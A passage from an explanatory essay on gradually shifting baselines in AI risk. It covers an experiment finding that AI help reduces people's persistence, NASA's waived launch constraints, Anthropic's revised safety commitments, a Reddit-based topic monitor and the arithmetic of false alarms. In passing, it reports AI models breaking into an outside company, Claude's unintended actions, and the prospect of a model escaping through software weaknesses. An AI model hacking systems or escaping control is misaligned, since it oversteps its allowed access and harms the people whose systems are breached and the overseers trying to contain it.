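The researchers are more hopeful than the first premise suggests. They think steady progress is predictable and gives governments time to prepare. But it only does so if someone is comparing the present with a fixed point in the past, not just with last year. The study is also limited evidence about danger, because it covers office tasks, not hacking, and its data end before the break-ins. Smooth progress in a skill can still produce a sudden event. A model that gradually gets better at finding weaknesses in software may do no harm until it finds one that lets it escape.

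### A cost that people might not notice

A danger is easier to overlook if it never produces an event. Grace Liu, who led the lake-freeze experiments, has since tested whether AI help makes people worse at working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. For the first part of the session, Liu's team gave randomly chosen participants an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. Then they removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

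| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without knowing fractions. When the researchers screened everyone beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

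In the improved version, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. That group later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had done about equally well on the initial problems.

The control group had spent the session practising, so some of the gap may reflect practice that the AI users missed rather than an ability they lost. Participants took the test immediately and earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last an hour or build up over years. They suggest that it comes from a moving baseline, since someone who gets answers in seconds may come to feel that ten minutes of effort is unreasonable. Rachit Dubey, one of the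 researchers, told Harrison Dupré, in *AI Use Appears to Have a "Boiling Frog" Effect on Human Cognition*, that people were "not willing to try" once the AI was taken away.

If the effect accumulates, people could easily miss it, because they would seldom work without the tool and their results with it would look good. But the experiments didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any change. Researchers could find out by testing regular users without AI every few months and asking them to predict their score before each test.

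### Remedies

Most proposed remedies try to stop the standard from moving along with the thing it measures.

#### Thresholds written in advance

A threshold is of little use if the people under pressure to proceed can set it aside, as happened at NASA. Under the agency's rules, the launch constraint of 1985 should have held until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur. But Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager who imposed it, could also waive it, and he did so before every launch. Five days before Challenger's last flight, someone mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

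AI developers have a mixed record. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold related to biological weapons. This is some evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. But TIME reported that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because it thought pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued. It may have been right, but a promise offers limited protection if the company can revise it when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage.

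#### Dated records and either-or signs

Dated forecasts have corrected individual forecasters' memories of what they had expected, but nobody has shown that such records lead organisations to act sooner. NASA had records of the original design, which allowed no erosion, yet its reviewers still asked whether new damage was within past experience. Records might help more if each review had to start from the oldest standard instead of the latest.

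In the lake-freeze experiments, either-or signs made a slow trend more striking, though the sessions lasted only a few minutes. Such signs may suit AI less well. Whether a lake freezes can change from one winter to the next, but the answer to "Has a model broken into an outside company?" became yes in 2026 and can't change again. Asking each quarter whether it had happened in the past three months would keep the sign useful if companies had to report every case.

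#### Watching what users post

Dai and colleagues, the Berkeley team that studied r/ChatGPT, also built an automatic monitor. It learns topics from past posts and sends an alert when a chosen topic's share of new posts has risen more than 5% above its earlier average. The team set it to keep the chance of ever sending a false alert below 10%. When they ran it on old data, it flagged the growth in posts about therapy on October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

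This was a reconstruction, and the researchers chose by hand which topics to watch, presumably knowing by then that therapy mattered. Versions using topics learned from ChatGPT's first sixteen weeks never sent an alert, because those topics described later posts about therapy poorly. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have thought them important. The monitor can detect that a subject is becoming more common, but people still have to decide whether that is a problem. The monitor also can't detect harms that users don't post about, such as a slow loss of skill.

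#### The price of false alarms

All of these remedies would sometimes raise false alarms, but they can still be worthwhile. If responding costs C and the disaster it would prevent costs L, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is above C/L. If the disaster costs 100 times as much as the response, that threshold is 1%. If each warning carried a 2% chance of disaster, responding to all of them would be right, even though about 49 in 50 would be false.

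People get used to alarms too. Suppose each false alarm made people 5% less likely to respond to the next one. After 49 false alarms they would respond only 8% of the time, and the alarm would be nearly useless in real danger. This is a good reason to match the response to the evidence. A company can investigate every odd result without much effort and halt development only when it sees signs that it specified in advance. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic described the impact of Claude's unintended actions as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have disrupted its work far less than a pause in training would have.
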